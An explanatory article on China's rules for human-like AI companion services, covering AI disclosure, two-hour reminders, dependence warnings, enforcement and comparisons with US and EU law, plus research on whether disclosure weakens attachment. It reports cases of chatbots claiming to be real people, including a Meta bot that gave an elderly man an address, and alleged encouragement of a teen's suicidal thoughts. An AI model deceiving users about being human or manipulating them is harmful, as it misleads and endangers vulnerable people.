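# AI disclosure, two-hour reminders and overdependence warnings in China's draft rules for human-like AI

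## The draft rules and their three provisions on attachment

Since 15 July 2026, companies in China that offer AI services imitating a person and interacting emotionally with users have had three duties aimed at emotional attachment. They must tell users that they are talking to an AI. They must remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use. When a user shows signs of excessive dependence, they must also remind that user, by pop-up or another conspicuous means, that an AI is producing the replies.

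The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) published the draft Interim Measures for the Administration of AI Anthropomorphic Interaction Services for comment on 27 December 2025 (国家互联网信息办公室, 2025). The CAC and four other central bodies issued a binding version, the final Measures, on 10 April 2026. They kept all three provisions, with changes of wording. Both versions regulate human-like AI services (拟人化互动服务), meaning AI that simulates a person's character, thinking and way of talking, and interacts emotionally with the public in mainland China.

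The CAC, the country's top internet regulator, coordinates supervision of these services nationwide. *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026), by two analysts at the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, describes the draft as a marked expansion of Chinese AI governance. The early rules mostly protected existing controls on online content, while the draft deals with psychological harm.

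Chinese law ranks its texts by who issues them. Statutes come from the National People's Congress and its Standing Committee, administrative regulations from the State Council (the central government), and departmental rules from individual ministries and agencies. In an interview for the Legal Daily (法治日报) article *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法》施行 “机械陪伴者”如何通过伦理安全关* (2026), the law professor Zhang Li classed the final Measures as departmental rules, which rank below statutes such as the Civil Code and the Personal Information Protection Law. The Measures are binding despite being called "interim" (暂行), and they have a starting date but no end date. 贾 and 龙 (2026), two lawyers at the firm Han Kun, note in *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法（征求意见稿）》速评* that China has no statute devoted to AI, so the regulator had to base the draft on general laws about cybersecurity, data and personal information.

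The rules most clearly cover companion apps, which mainly offer conversation with an AI character as a friend, partner, relative or confidant. Just Security, a US law and policy site, describes companion systems as "products built around emotional attachment". Emotional attachment here means a bond that a user feels with an AI character, which may be harmless or even helpful. Asia Times cites a 2025 study of Chinese companion users in which frequent use was associated with less loneliness and better well-being, but also with more dependence, which did not cancel the benefits. The rules address excessive dependence (过度依赖), meaning reliance that has become harmful, though neither version defines the term.

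The duties fall on the provider, which the draft defined as any organisation or individual that uses AI to offer a human-like service. A single developer could therefore qualify as easily as a large platform. The final Measures still use the term but no longer define it.

It is difficult to determine how many people in China use companion apps. SiliconANGLE (2025) cites an October 2025 *South China Morning Post* report that the country had more than 515 million generative-AI users. That figure covers all kinds of generative AI, so it is only an upper limit on the number of companion-app users. The same article cites research in *Frontiers in Psychology* in which 45.8% of Chinese university students had used an AI chatbot in the previous 30 days. Those students reported markedly more depression than non-users, but this difference does not establish whether chatbot use lowers students' mood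 or students use chatbots because their mood is already low.

### Why the regulator acted

China has restricted young people's screen time for years. As Singer and Sheehan recount, minors face tight limits on video games and may not use their phones at school, and mobile internet companies must offer a "minor mode" that parents can switch on. The 2023 rules on generative AI included a vague call to combat addiction, but it was never spelled out or enforced. The draft was the first to apply such anti-addiction measures to AI systems. It also went further than the gaming limits, because its two-hour reminder and dependence warning apply to users of all ages.

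The cases that drew attention to the danger were mostly American. After a Florida teenager died by suicide, his mother sued Google and Character.AI, a US company whose app lets users talk with invented characters. She alleged that her son had become deeply attached to one character and that it had subtly encouraged his suicidal thoughts. The parties have since settled. Singer and Sheehan report that people in Chinese policy circles often cite this lawsuit, and that the attention led an important Chinese standards body to add the risk to its AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 in September 2025. The framework lists "addiction and dependence on anthropomorphic interaction AI products" among the technology's dangers, along with the products' power to influence what users do. The draft rules, which came three months later, included duties to address that risk.

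China also had a case in June 2025, when Shanghai's internet regulator summoned the company behind Zhumengdao, a Chinese app for chatting with AI characters, over sexually suggestive conversations that minors could reach. The complaint concerned content more than dependence, and Singer and Sheehan wrote in February 2026 that China had still seen no incident as highly publicised as the American ones. The Han Kun lawyers think press reports of extreme incidents sped up the demand for rules, but they do not say which incidents.

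The CAC's own explanation is broader. *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction* (Jiang, 2026), a *China Daily* report, covers the reasons an agency official gave on the day the final text came out. The official said the rules aimed to promote healthy development of the services and protect national security, the public interest, and the lawful rights of individuals and organisations. The official noted fast growth in cultural uses, childcare and company for the elderly, and listed concerns about harm to minors, online information security, people's health and safety, and "deeper ethical problems". That list does not name dependence, but *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行* (郭, 2026), an *Economic Information Daily* report from the day the rules took effect, gives users' emotional dependence as an example of the deeper risks that had begun to surface. *中國施行AI擬人互動服務管理辦法*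 (2026), a report by the news agency 香港中通社, links the reminders about the AI's identity to a related worry that long use blurs the line between human and machine relationships.

Xin Yanyan, deputy secretary-general of the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, explains the reasoning more fully in an interview, Legal Affairs Reference's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026). In Xin's account, a chatbot answers at any hour and mostly agrees, so it spares the user the friction of dealing with other people. Feeling understood, the user reveals more, and the service can use that information to tailor its responses further. The user comes to trust the service more and spends longer on it. In time the user loses the correction that real relationships supply, which Xin considers most dangerous for people who were already lonely or anxious. AI disclosure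 matters in this account because it dispels an illusion of empathy at the start of the process. This is an expert's account of the mechanism, and a reader could accept every step and still doubt that a pop-up would interrupt it.

Chinese surveys have added to the concern. 董 (2026), in *给AI的“人情味”划条红线*, a commentary for *Zhejiang Daily*, cites a hospital team in Wenzhou that surveyed more than 40,000 schoolchildren and found that about 13% of adolescents used AI so much that it interfered with normal life. It also cites the China Youth and Children Research Center, which found that over a fifth of students wanted to talk only to an AI when something troubled them. Both surveys are about young people, and the first measures overuse of AI in general, not just of AI companions. They are better evidence for special protection of minors than for reminders to adults.

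The *People's Daily* commentary *严禁向未成年人提供虚拟亲密关系服务* (环球网) blames the business model. It accuses companies of seeking traffic and money by targeting minors' wish for care with "virtual partners" who grant every request. It adds that existing apps' special modes for minors were often a formality, with no compulsory identity check.

The Chinese government has also encouraged the development of AI companions. Two scholars at Xiamen University, 董 and 汪 (2026), point out that its 2017 AI development plan called for assistants capable of emotional interaction, and that a 2025 State Council policy urged faster development of "companion-type" applications. The draft rules encouraged providers to expand into companionship for the elderly. The government therefore has a reason to prefer notices and reminders to a ban, at least for adults, because it wants these products but fears some of their effects.

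### What the draft articles required

Five articles of the draft relate to attachment. Some require providers to give users information, and others restrict what providers may build.

| Draft article | What providers had to do | Kind of rule | Counterpart in the final Measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Be able to warn of dependence risks, and never make replacing social contact or inducing dependence a design goal | Limit on design | Article 10 |
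| 11 | Assess users' emotions and dependence, and step in on finding extreme emotions or addiction | Duty to detect and duty to intervene | Article 13 |
| 16 | Tell users that they are interacting with an AI, with pop-up reminders at first use, at each new login and on signs of excessive dependence | Notice | Article 18 |
| 17 | Prompt users to pause after more than two hours of continuous use | Time prompt | Article 18 |
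| 18 | Give users of companionship services an easy way out, and stop when they ask to leave | Limit on design | Article 19 |

The draft called the pop-ups in Articles 16 and 17 dynamic reminders because, unlike a fixed label on the screen, they appear during use when something triggers them. A user can close one and carry on. Neither article obliged the provider to end the session or lock the account.

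The dependence warning in Article 16 also relied on Article 11. A clock can trigger the two-hour reminder, but a provider can send a dependence warning only after assessing a user's state and judging that the user depends too much on the service. Article 16 required the provider to remind the dependent user that the replies came from an AI, which is much the same message that every user had already received on first opening the app. It did not require the warning to mention dependence. Any stronger response had to come under Article 11, which referred to "necessary measures" and left the choice largely to the provider.

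Loose wording of this kind is common in Chinese AI regulation. According to Singer and Sheehan, regulators write fairly general requirements and leave definitions and compliance methods to technical standards bodies. For these rules, that body is TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, which invited submissions for an accompanying standard while the draft was still under revision. They warn that this method, if done badly, could produce vague regulations with overly prescriptive compliance demands.

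### From draft to binding rules

The public had until 25 January 2026 to comment by email or post. *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*, from the policy newsletter Geopolitechs, reported heated discussion of the draft in China's AI community. The final text followed on 10 April and took effect on 15 July, giving providers a little over three months' notice.

Where the CAC had drafted alone, five bodies issued the result:

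- the Cyberspace Administration of China
- the National Development and Reform Commission, which is the economic planning agency
- the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology
- the Ministry of Public Security
- the State Administration for Market Regulation

The five bodies issued the Measures jointly as Order No. 21, according to the full Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa (シティユーワ法律事務所), *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). The joint signature matters in practice because the final text gives the police and the industry ministry a role in enforcement alongside the CAC.

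The revision added support for domestic algorithms and chips, standards, and public AI literacy. Geopolitechs' *China Rolls Out Interim Regulations on AI Human-Like Interaction Services* interprets these additions as an attempt to leave the industry room to grow. The revision also tightened the rules on minors' use. The draft would have let minors use companionship services with a guardian's consent, whereas the final Measures forbid providers to offer them virtual partners, virtual relatives or similar intimate relationships.

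Four other Han Kun lawyers, 段, 王 and colleagues (2026), note in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* that the Measures came out within the same few weeks as rules on ethics review for AI, a standards system for humanoid robots, and draft rules on digital humans. A provider whose AI companion also has an animated face or a robot body may therefore have to meet several sets of requirements.

### Safety assessments, app stores and fines

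Officials, led by the CAC, enforce the Measures mainly through paperwork and inspection, and much less through lawsuits. Singer and Sheehan contrast this with California's 2025 law on companion chatbots, which lets individual users sue for damages.

Its main instrument is the safety assessment, which the provider carries out and submits to the CAC's office in its province. Several events trigger one:

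- launching a human-like AI service, or adding related functions to an existing one
- a major change to the service that results from new technology
- reaching 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users
- a safety risk that could affect national security or the public interest
- other circumstances that the authorities specify, or a direct notice from them

Launching a service is enough to require an assessment, so small new providers have to file one too. The user thresholds mainly affect services that have grown since launch.

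Under the draft, the assessment had to cover how providers were carrying out Articles 8 to 20, which included all three attachment provisions. The final version instead lists specific headings, including safety safeguards, training data, the handling of users in extreme situations, numbers of users and time spent, protection of minors and the elderly, and complaints, but has no heading for dependence. A provincial office can still ask about dependence under safety safeguards, and the figures on time spent would give it some idea of heavy use, but a provider could fill in every heading without stating how many dependence warnings it had sent.

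Provincial offices review the reports in writing every year and check the facts behind them. If an assessment is missing or improper, the office orders a new one by a deadline and may inspect the provider on site. Providers must also file their algorithms with the CAC under older rules on recommendation algorithms, and the authorities review those filings annually. If officials find a serious risk or an incident, they may summon the company's head or legal representative for a formal talk and require changes.

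App stores must also verify a human-like AI app's safety assessment and filings before listing it. If a store finds a violation, it must refuse the app, post a warning, suspend it or remove it. This gives the authorities some influence over small developers they might never inspect.

Under the draft, officials would penalize violations under existing statutes or administrative regulations where those applied. Where none applied, the draft provided for a warning or public criticism and an order to correct the problem. If the provider refused or the case was serious, it provided for suspension of the service. The draft contained no fines of its own.

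The final Measures keep these escalating penalties and add fines. According to City-Yuwa's translation, officials may also require a provider to suspend new account registrations while it corrects a problem. If the provider refuses to correct it, or the circumstances are serious, officials order it to stop the service and may fine it 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (roughly $1,400 to $14,000). If the violation has endangered people's life or health and resulted in harm, the fine is 100,000 to 200,000 yuan.

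PwC's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》正式落地* (2023) reports that regulators deleted the fines from the CAC's draft rules on generative AI before issuing them in 2023, and explains the deletion as a way to balance regulation against the growth of the technology. The fines in the new draft suggest a firmer attitude to emotional harm, though the sums are small for any company with a million users. An order to stop the service, or removal from the app stores, would cost such a company far more.

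## What users must be told about the AI, and when

Companion app users in China may see three kinds of message about AI. A standing notice tells them they are talking to an AI and not a natural person. A content label marks text, sound or video as AI-generated. A dynamic reminder, such as a pop-up, appears during use.

The notice concerns whether the user is dealing with an AI, and the label concerns whether the content is AI-generated. They are easy to confuse because a single line on a chat screen can serve as both, but sometimes only one applies. A customer whose shop assistant pastes an AI-written reply into a chat is still dealing with a human. When a companion app sends a user an ordinary photograph, the partner is an AI but the photograph is not AI-generated.

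The content labels come from older rules, the Measures on labelling AI-generated content (人工智能生成合成内容标识办法), which the CAC and three other bodies issued in March 2025. The Measures took effect on 1 September 2025. They distinguish explicit labels, which users can clearly perceive, from implicit labels, which providers embed in a file's data. An explicit label can be text, sound or graphics, and providers can put it in the content itself or on the user interface.

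Article 4 of the labelling rules, which the Cyberspace Administration of China's *9月起施行！网信办发布AI生成合成内容标识办法* reproduces, lets providers mark a text at its start, at its end or at a suitable point in between, or place a conspicuous notice on the interface or near the text. A companion app can therefore show one fixed line on the chat screen instead of labelling every message. The national standard GB 45438-2025, which took effect on the same day as the rules, has an annex with examples of such interface labels.

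### Draft Article 16, trigger by trigger

Draft Article 16 began by requiring providers to tell all users conspicuously that they were interacting with an AI and not a natural person. This duty applied at all times, and a fixed line on the screen would presumably have met it.

The article's three pop-ups had a slightly different message: they had to remind users that the content of the interaction was AI-generated. They resembled content labels, but appeared at first use, at each new login and when a user showed signs of excessive dependence.

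The pop-up at first use would have appeared before new users formed any bond with the AI. But it would also have appeared when they were least likely to mistake the AI for a person, because most would have just installed an app that advertises AI characters.

The login pop-up was meant for returning users, but how often they saw it would have depended on the app's design. Someone who logged out of a website every night would have seen it every day. But many phone apps keep people logged in for months, and the draft did not require providers to log anyone out, so even a daily user might hardly ever have seen the reminder.

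Only the dependence trigger concerned the user's own condition. It applied when a user showed a tendency (倾向) towards excessive dependence or addiction, so providers were supposed to act before the problem was well established.

### What the final Article 18 changed

Article 18 of the final Measures, in City-Yuwa's translation, requires providers to carry out their duty to label AI-generated content and to take "effective measures" to tell users that they are interacting with an AI service, not a natural person. The final text keeps the dependence pop-up, with nearly the same message, but drops the pop-ups at first use and at login.

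段, 王 and colleagues treat the disclosure duty as a continuation of the existing labelling rules. If they are right, a provider whose labels already complied in September 2025 meets part of the duty, but probably not all of it, because Article 18 lists the label and the notice as separate tasks. A user could read "content generated by AI" at the bottom of a screen and still think a person was choosing what to send. A cautious provider would word the line to cover both the content and the conversation partner.

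The change from a conspicuous notice to "effective measures" is harder to interpret. The new wording appears to require that the notice work, not just that it be easy to see. Taken literally, this is stricter, since users could see a notice without understanding it. But the Measures contain no test of effectiveness. They don't specify the notice's wording, size or position, or what share of users must understand it. Without a test, officials will most likely check only whether a notice exists. The technical standard that accompanies the rules would be the natural place to add a test.

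The final text therefore does not require AI-disclosure pop-ups for adults who show no sign of dependence. The standing notice and the label are enough, and the two-hour reminder need not mention AI. Providers may still show the pop-ups that the draft would have required.

A likely reason for the cut is that a permanent line on the screen already tells users what a login pop-up would repeat. California's legislators narrowed their bill on companion chatbots, SB 243, in a similar way. An earlier version required a notice at the start of any interaction and at least every three hours after that, according to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. The law as passed guarantees the three-hour notice only to users the company knows are minors.

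How much users lose by this depends on whether disclosure weakens attachment at all. 段, 王 and colleagues expect it to make emotional dependence much less likely, but they give no data to support this.

### Four hard cases

It seems clear that a provider of a voice companion with no screen can deliver all these messages by sound. The labelling rules allow audio services to use a spoken prompt or a rhythm cue at the start, at the end or at a suitable point in between. Article 18 lets providers give the dependence reminder by pop-up "or another conspicuous means". Article 19 requires them to let users quit by voice control, among other means, so the drafters evidently had voice products in mind.

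It is less clear how often a provider must repeat the notice during a long call, or whether a rhythm cue, meaning a pattern of tones, would count as an effective measure. Such a cue informs only listeners who already know what it means, so a spoken sentence is safer. Notices on voice calls matter. 段, 王 and colleagues argue that text and voice services without a body or face often invite more emotional projection, because users have more room to imagine the partner.

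If a user asks a character whether it is a real person, the model might stay in role and answer yes. The final Measures do not expressly forbid this. The provider can point out that the fixed notice above the chat was correct throughout. An official could reply that a notice is not effective if the product contradicts it, especially when the user asked sincerely.

Other articles restrict an AI's claim to be human only in extreme cases. Draft Article 7 prohibited services from making "false promises" that seriously affected users' behaviour, but its counterpart in the final rules, Article 8, omits this item. Article 8 still prohibits psychological manipulation that leads users into unreasonable decisions and harms their lawful interests. That would probably cover a claim to be human that persuades someone to send money, but probably not the same claim in a detective story the user asked for.

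Washington State's rule is clearer. From 2027, providers there must prevent chatbots from expressly representing themselves as human to any user (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*). Several other states require this only for minors.

The Measures define the service by its emotional interaction, not by the device, so they can cover a talking toy or smart speaker used by an older person. A son or daughter will often set the device up, so the first-use reminder in the draft might have appeared on the relative's phone. A speaker that stays logged in would never have triggered the draft's login reminder. Dropping these two reminders has therefore made little difference to these older users.

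Article 15 requires providers to guide older people in healthy use, point out safety risks conspicuously, and respond promptly to their questions and requests for help. It does not specify whether those risks include forgetting that they are talking to an AI. Someone with memory loss may forget an explanation by the next day, and the Measures set no interval for repeating it.

Draft Article 13 would have banned providers from simulating an older user's relatives, but the final Measures ban virtual relatives only for minors. A speaker may therefore talk to an elderly woman like her absent son, and disclosure is now one of the main protections against her mistaking it for him.

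Someone who has invented a character's name, history and way of talking cannot be deceived about what it is. Article 18 makes no exception for such users, and showing a fixed line on the screen takes the provider almost no effort. The dependence pop-up is odder here because these users have no false belief to correct, though it could still interrupt a long session.

European and Californian law leave more room for argument. The EU's AI Act requires no notice where the AI is obvious from the circumstances and context of use, though the law firm Mishcon de Reya notes that the European Commission's guidelines limit this exception. California's test is whether a reasonable person would be misled. Under either test, a provider could argue that the character's author needs no notice, but the argument weakens once the author shares the character with strangers.

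### Cui Jingzi's case for fuller disclosure

Cui Jingzi, a postdoctoral researcher in law at the Beijing Institute of Technology, argued in 法治日报 on 26 November 2026 that if many users already know they are talking to an AI, providers could tell them something more useful. Cui wants substantive disclosure instead of a formal label. Providers would have to explain the nature of the service, the limits of what it can do, and any important charges. In settings such as psychological counselling, they would also have to state clearly that the service has no professional qualifications, so that users do not mistakenly rely on it.

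A lonely user can know that a character is software without knowing that it has no clinical training, or what the next stage of the relationship will cost. The final Measures come closest to requiring disclosure of these facts in Article 31, which makes services that touch on health or finance also comply with the rules of those sectors. Article 31 does not itself require providers to tell users anything.

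Tobey and colleagues report that several American states' companion-chatbot laws prohibit providers from letting a bot present itself as a mental health professional. Colorado's ban also covers other licensed occupations, including dietitians and attorneys. But a ban on false claims is weaker than Cui's proposal, since a bot that never mentions qualifications complies with it. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) notes that California does require one substantive warning, with operators having to disclose that companion chatbots may not suit some minors.

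Cui also thinks that a user's knowledge that the partner was an AI should not alone settle whether the provider is liable for manipulation, because frequent interaction and growing dependence gradually weaken a person's careful judgement. Cui would instead ask whether the user's decisions were voluntary and genuine, considering factors such as the purpose and duration of the interaction. Cui would also explicitly blacklist designs that make users feel guilty to keep them from leaving, and designs that promise exclusivity to draw them into irrational spending.

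A practical objection is that each added disclosure makes the notice longer, and people tend not to read long notices. A provider could reduce the problem by giving each fact when it matters, such as the price before a purchase and the AI's lack of qualifications when a conversation turns to therapy. Cui's proposal is compatible with this but does not specify the timing. The argument about liability is the stronger half of the proposal because it holds even if nobody reads the disclosures.

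### How American and European rules compare

The Chinese rule took effect after some foreign rules and before others. New York's companion law, Article 47 of its General Business Law, has applied since 5 November 2025, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). California's SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026, and Olshan's *Looking ahead to 2026* (2025) reports that users harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation plus legal fees. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026.

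| Rule | Who must be told | When | How often | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, final Article 18 | Every user | No set moment for the notice; a pop-up on signs of excessive dependence | No fixed interval | The CAC and other departments |
| California, SB 243 as passed in 2025 | Any user, if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the bot human; all known minors | No set moment | At least every three hours for known minors | Injured users, through lawsuits |
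| New York, Article 47 | Every user | At the start of an interaction | At least every three hours | The state attorney general |
| EU, AI Act Article 50(1) | Anyone who interacts directly with the AI, unless it is obvious | By the first interaction | No repeat required | National market surveillance authorities |

Singer and Sheehan compare California's three-hour reminder with China's two-hour one. China's reminder comes sooner, but in its final form it has to mention only the time. New York's three-hour notice repeats that the partner is an AI, as does California's notice to minors, which also recommends a break. New York therefore requires more repeated AI disclosure to ordinary adults than China does.

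The EU rule, like China's, separates the notice to users from the label on content. Article 50 requires providers to inform people that they are dealing with an AI, and separately requires machine-readable marks on generated content. The law firm Cobalt notes that the Digital Omnibus, a July 2026 regulation that postponed other parts of the AI Act, did not change Article 50's starting date. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) describes one grace period, which ended on 2 December 2026, for marking content from systems already on the market. There was no grace period for the duty to inform people that they are dealing with an AI.

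The European Commission's guidelines on Article 50 are not binding. The Commission approved their content on 20 July but left formal adoption until all the translations were ready (*Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission*, 2026).

American law is changing fastest. Tobey and colleagues counted twelve states with companion-chatbot laws by September 2026. The laws of New York, California and Hawaii were already in effect, and the other nine start in 2027. All twelve require AI disclosure. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) sorts eleven of them by how often the reminder must appear:

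- every three hours for all users: Colorado, Georgia, Iowa, New York and Rhode Island
- every three hours for minors only: California, Idaho, Nebraska and Oregon
- every three hours for adults and every hour for minors: Connecticut and Washington

The two states that acted first have since passed further laws to protect minors. California's governor signed SB 1119 on 10 September 2026. The law limits the time that minors can spend with chatbots and requires companies to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). It also amends the section of the state code that contains SB 243's disclosure duties (GovBuddy, 2026, *SB 1119*).

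According to *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026), SB 1119 requires operators to either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors. This could widen the older law's reach, because an operator that checks ages will also know which users must receive the three-hour notice.

New York's newer law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It bars developers from designing chatbots that pretend to be human in conversations with children (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*).

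Xin Yanyan argues in a 2026 journal article that these rules reflect different principles. In Xin's view, the New York and California laws treat AI as a neutral tool, let adults decide how close they want to get to it, and intervene only in extreme cases such as suicide. China's draft, in Xin's reading, assumes that users are vulnerable and tries to shape the relationship itself. The disclosure rules fit this contrast fairly well, since New York requires reminders for everyone at the same interval, while China requires its pop-up only for people who seem to be in trouble. The newer state laws fit it less well, because most of them also require providers to take measures against emotional manipulation and dependency when the user is a minor.

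## Does knowing it is an AI weaken attachment?

Lawmakers who require AI disclosure as a protection against emotional attachment seldom explain how it is supposed to work. They appear to expect that people who know they are talking to an AI will become less attached to it, or at least less harmfully attached. Set out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. Harmful attachment rests partly on users forgetting or misjudging what their partner is.
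2. A reminder corrects that mistake.
3. The correction weakens the attachment.
4. The reminder does no greater harm than it prevents.

The argument holds only if all four premises are true. If users are not mistaken about what they are talking to, a reminder corrects nothing. If they are mistaken but their attachment does not depend on the mistake, a reminder informs them without weakening their attachment.

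One supporter of reminders is Liu Xiaochun, who teaches at the University of Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. In Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026), Liu argues that when users begin to confuse virtual emotional connections with real relationships, the system should remind them, "This is a machine, not a real person." Liu would also encourage these users to spend more time with friends and family. This reminder would appear once a user's judgement has started to slip, unlike a notice at sign-up, which comes before any confusion. The final Measures roughly follow this pattern, since the only pop-up they keep is the one for dependence.

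American lawmakers reasoned similarly. According to a California Legislature analysis of SB 243, these products "may blur the line between simulation and reality", and some users reported intense emotional dependency. Xin Yanyan's account, in which disclosure dispels an illusion of empathy, relies on the same idea. The idea has common-sense appeal. If someone stays up late with a character because they half believe it would miss them, they might go to bed after a timely reminder that it is an AI.

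### What users get wrong about their partner

"Confusion" can mean at least three different mistakes:

- believing that the partner is a human being
- knowing that it is an AI, but losing sight of this during an absorbing conversation
- knowing that it is an AI, but believing that it has feelings or cares about the user

Telling users that an AI is writing the replies corrects the belief that they are talking to a human, and it might also help users who have forgotten that they are talking to an AI. It does not address the belief that an AI has feelings. New York's notice must also state that the companion "is unable to feel human emotion", according to Higley (2026), in *How to signal chatbots aren't human*, an interview with the media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo.

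People sometimes mistake a chatbot for a human. The Wikipedia article *Deaths linked to chatbots* describes Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man who died in March 2025 after falling on his way to catch a train to meet "Big sis Billie", a Meta chatbot that had repeatedly told him it was real and had given him an address in New York. He had begun to have episodes of confusion earlier that year, and his family could not talk him out of the trip. The article also describes Alex Taylor, a 35-year-old man with diagnoses of schizophrenia and bipolar disorder, who became convinced that he was talking to a conscious being through ChatGPT. Police killed him in April 2025. A notice that the chatbot was an AI might have helped someone in Wongbandue's position, but it probably would not have contradicted what Taylor believed.

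People who use chatbots for support seem to rarely mistake them for humans. The American research institute Data & Society spent more than a year talking to chatbot users, therapists, developers and others. Oduro (2026), in *Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms*, reports that participants overall knew they were not talking to a human and still found comfort and relief in the conversations. They mostly used general chatbots, and people who agree to such interviews may be more reflective than average, so the finding does not rule out confusion among heavy users of companion apps.

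The China Youth and Children Research Center's survey also suggests that minors can become attached to an AI while knowing it is one. A fifth of minors said they wanted to talk only to an AI, which is worrying, but they could evidently tell an AI from a person.

Researchers have known since the 1960s that people respond socially to programs they know to be programs. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote an early chatbot called ELIZA. Its best-known version imitated a psychotherapist, largely by turning users' statements into questions. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with it. In the 1990s Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and their colleagues developed such observations into a general theory, which they called "Computers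 Are Social Actors" or the "media equation". It holds that people apply social habits such as politeness and stereotyping to machines without thinking about it.

Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intimacy*, use this research to explain why companion apps affect people so strongly. They argue that language, interactivity and a recognisable social role are enough to trigger a social response, and that companion apps provide all three continuously. They add that users may become emotionally invested during a conversation but judge it more soberly before or afterwards. Some deliberately treat the character as human to enjoy the conversation more, much as a reader can cry over a novel while knowing it is fiction.

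This gives supporters of reminders their best version of premise 1. A user may know that a companion is an AI but not have it in mind at midnight, and a pop-up could help them judge as soberly as they would in the morning. But a user who set that knowledge aside on purpose can do so again as soon as they close the pop-up.

Many users also become attached for reasons that don't depend on a mistaken belief. Wang Zhechen, a psychologist at Fudan University, told Xinhua that children and older adults are more prone to attachment because AI is always available, endlessly patient and unfailingly compliant. That description is more or less accurate. Campos-Castillo argues that users open up to a chatbot more readily because there is no person behind it who could tease them or turn a whole school or workplace against them. For someone who chose an AI partner for that reason, being told that it is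 an AI is a reminder of its main attraction.

Premise 1 is therefore literally true of a minority of users. Its weaker form, that users lose sight of the fact that they are talking to an AI, is plausible for a larger group. In *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) give another reason to be cautious about assuming that every user is fully aware. They argue that routine use can lead people to turn to AI for emotional support, contrary to the common assumption that they do so deliberately. Such users know from the start that they are dealing with software, but they may not have noticed that they now rely on it for comfort, and an AI-disclosure notice does not mention that.

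### What an AI label changes

Labeling experiments offer the most direct evidence on premises 2 and 3. Researchers show people the same supportive text, tell some that a human wrote it and others that an AI did, and compare their reactions. Since the text is identical, any difference must come from what people believe about its source.

*AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) came nearest to testing attachment. The researchers analysed data from 334 university students aged 18 to 35, recruited in Germany. Each student and an unseen partner exchanged answers to eight personal questions, on topics such as their most treasured memory. The partner's answers had been written in advance, some by human volunteers in a laboratory and the rest by Google's PaLM 2 model in the role of fictional students.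 The researchers chose at random whether to tell each student that the partner was a human or an AI. Afterwards the students rated how close they felt to the partner by choosing one of nine pictures of two overlapping circles.

Students who thought their partner was human averaged 4.17 on this scale, and those who thought it was an AI averaged 3.72, a gap of about a quarter of a standard deviation. In a random pairing of one student from each group, the one who thought their partner was human would report more closeness about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if the label made no difference. The label accounted for about 1.5% of the variation in closeness.

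Students who thought their partner was an AI still grew closer to it, by about 1.03 points between a baseline questionnaire and the end, compared with 1.21 points for students who thought their partner was human. By subtraction, more than half of the final gap already existed at the baseline, when the students had exchanged only a name, age, home town and subject of study. The AI label seems to have lowered initial closeness more than it slowed the bond's growth. That is awkward for a rule aimed at people who have used a companion for months and are well past that initial stage.

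Other experiments found effects in the same direction on how empathic a message seemed. Rubin, Li and colleagues ran nine studies with 6,282 participants for *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*. People rated identical AI-written messages as more empathic, supportive and authentic when they thought a human had sent them, according to a Hebrew University (2025) summary. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* reports a similar test with about 1,050 people. They rated medical advice as 0.27 standard deviations more empathic when it was labelled as human than when the same advice was labelled as AI. Crediting both a human and an AI lowered the ratings almost as much as the AI label did.

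AI-written messages often seem more empathic than human ones to begin with, and the label works against this effect. The review *AI-Generated Empathy* calls the two "dueling effects". In an experiment by Yin, Jia and Wakslak, participants described a difficult situation and received a reply from a human or an AI, with a true or false label. When the labels were accurate, people felt equally heard by either, according to *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*. The same paper describes an earlier study in which people talked about their feelings for 25 minutes and benefited about equally whether they believed the listener was a person or an AI.

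These results support premises 2 and 3 up to a point. People's beliefs about the source change how close and how supported they feel, in the direction that supporters of disclosure expect. But the experiments compare people who think they have an AI partner with people who think they have a human one, and nearly everyone on a companion app already knows the partner is an AI. The relevant comparison for the Chinese rule is between users who get a reminder of this and users who don't. A single reminder would probably make a difference of less than a quarter of a standard deviation, because it adds so little to what users already believe. Many reminders over several months might have a larger effect, or users might stop reading them.

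As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published randomised study in which some companion users saw repeated AI reminders, others did not, and researchers tracked their attachment. A provider could run one fairly cheaply, since it controls the pop-ups and can already see how long each person stays. Until someone does, estimates of how reminders affect attached users are extrapolated from studies of strangers who exchanged a few messages.

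### The three-week Replika experiment

A longer experiment gives indirect evidence on premise 3 because it measured how humanlike people thought their chatbot was. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a popular companion app, or playing word games such as Wordle. Of these, 155 finished.

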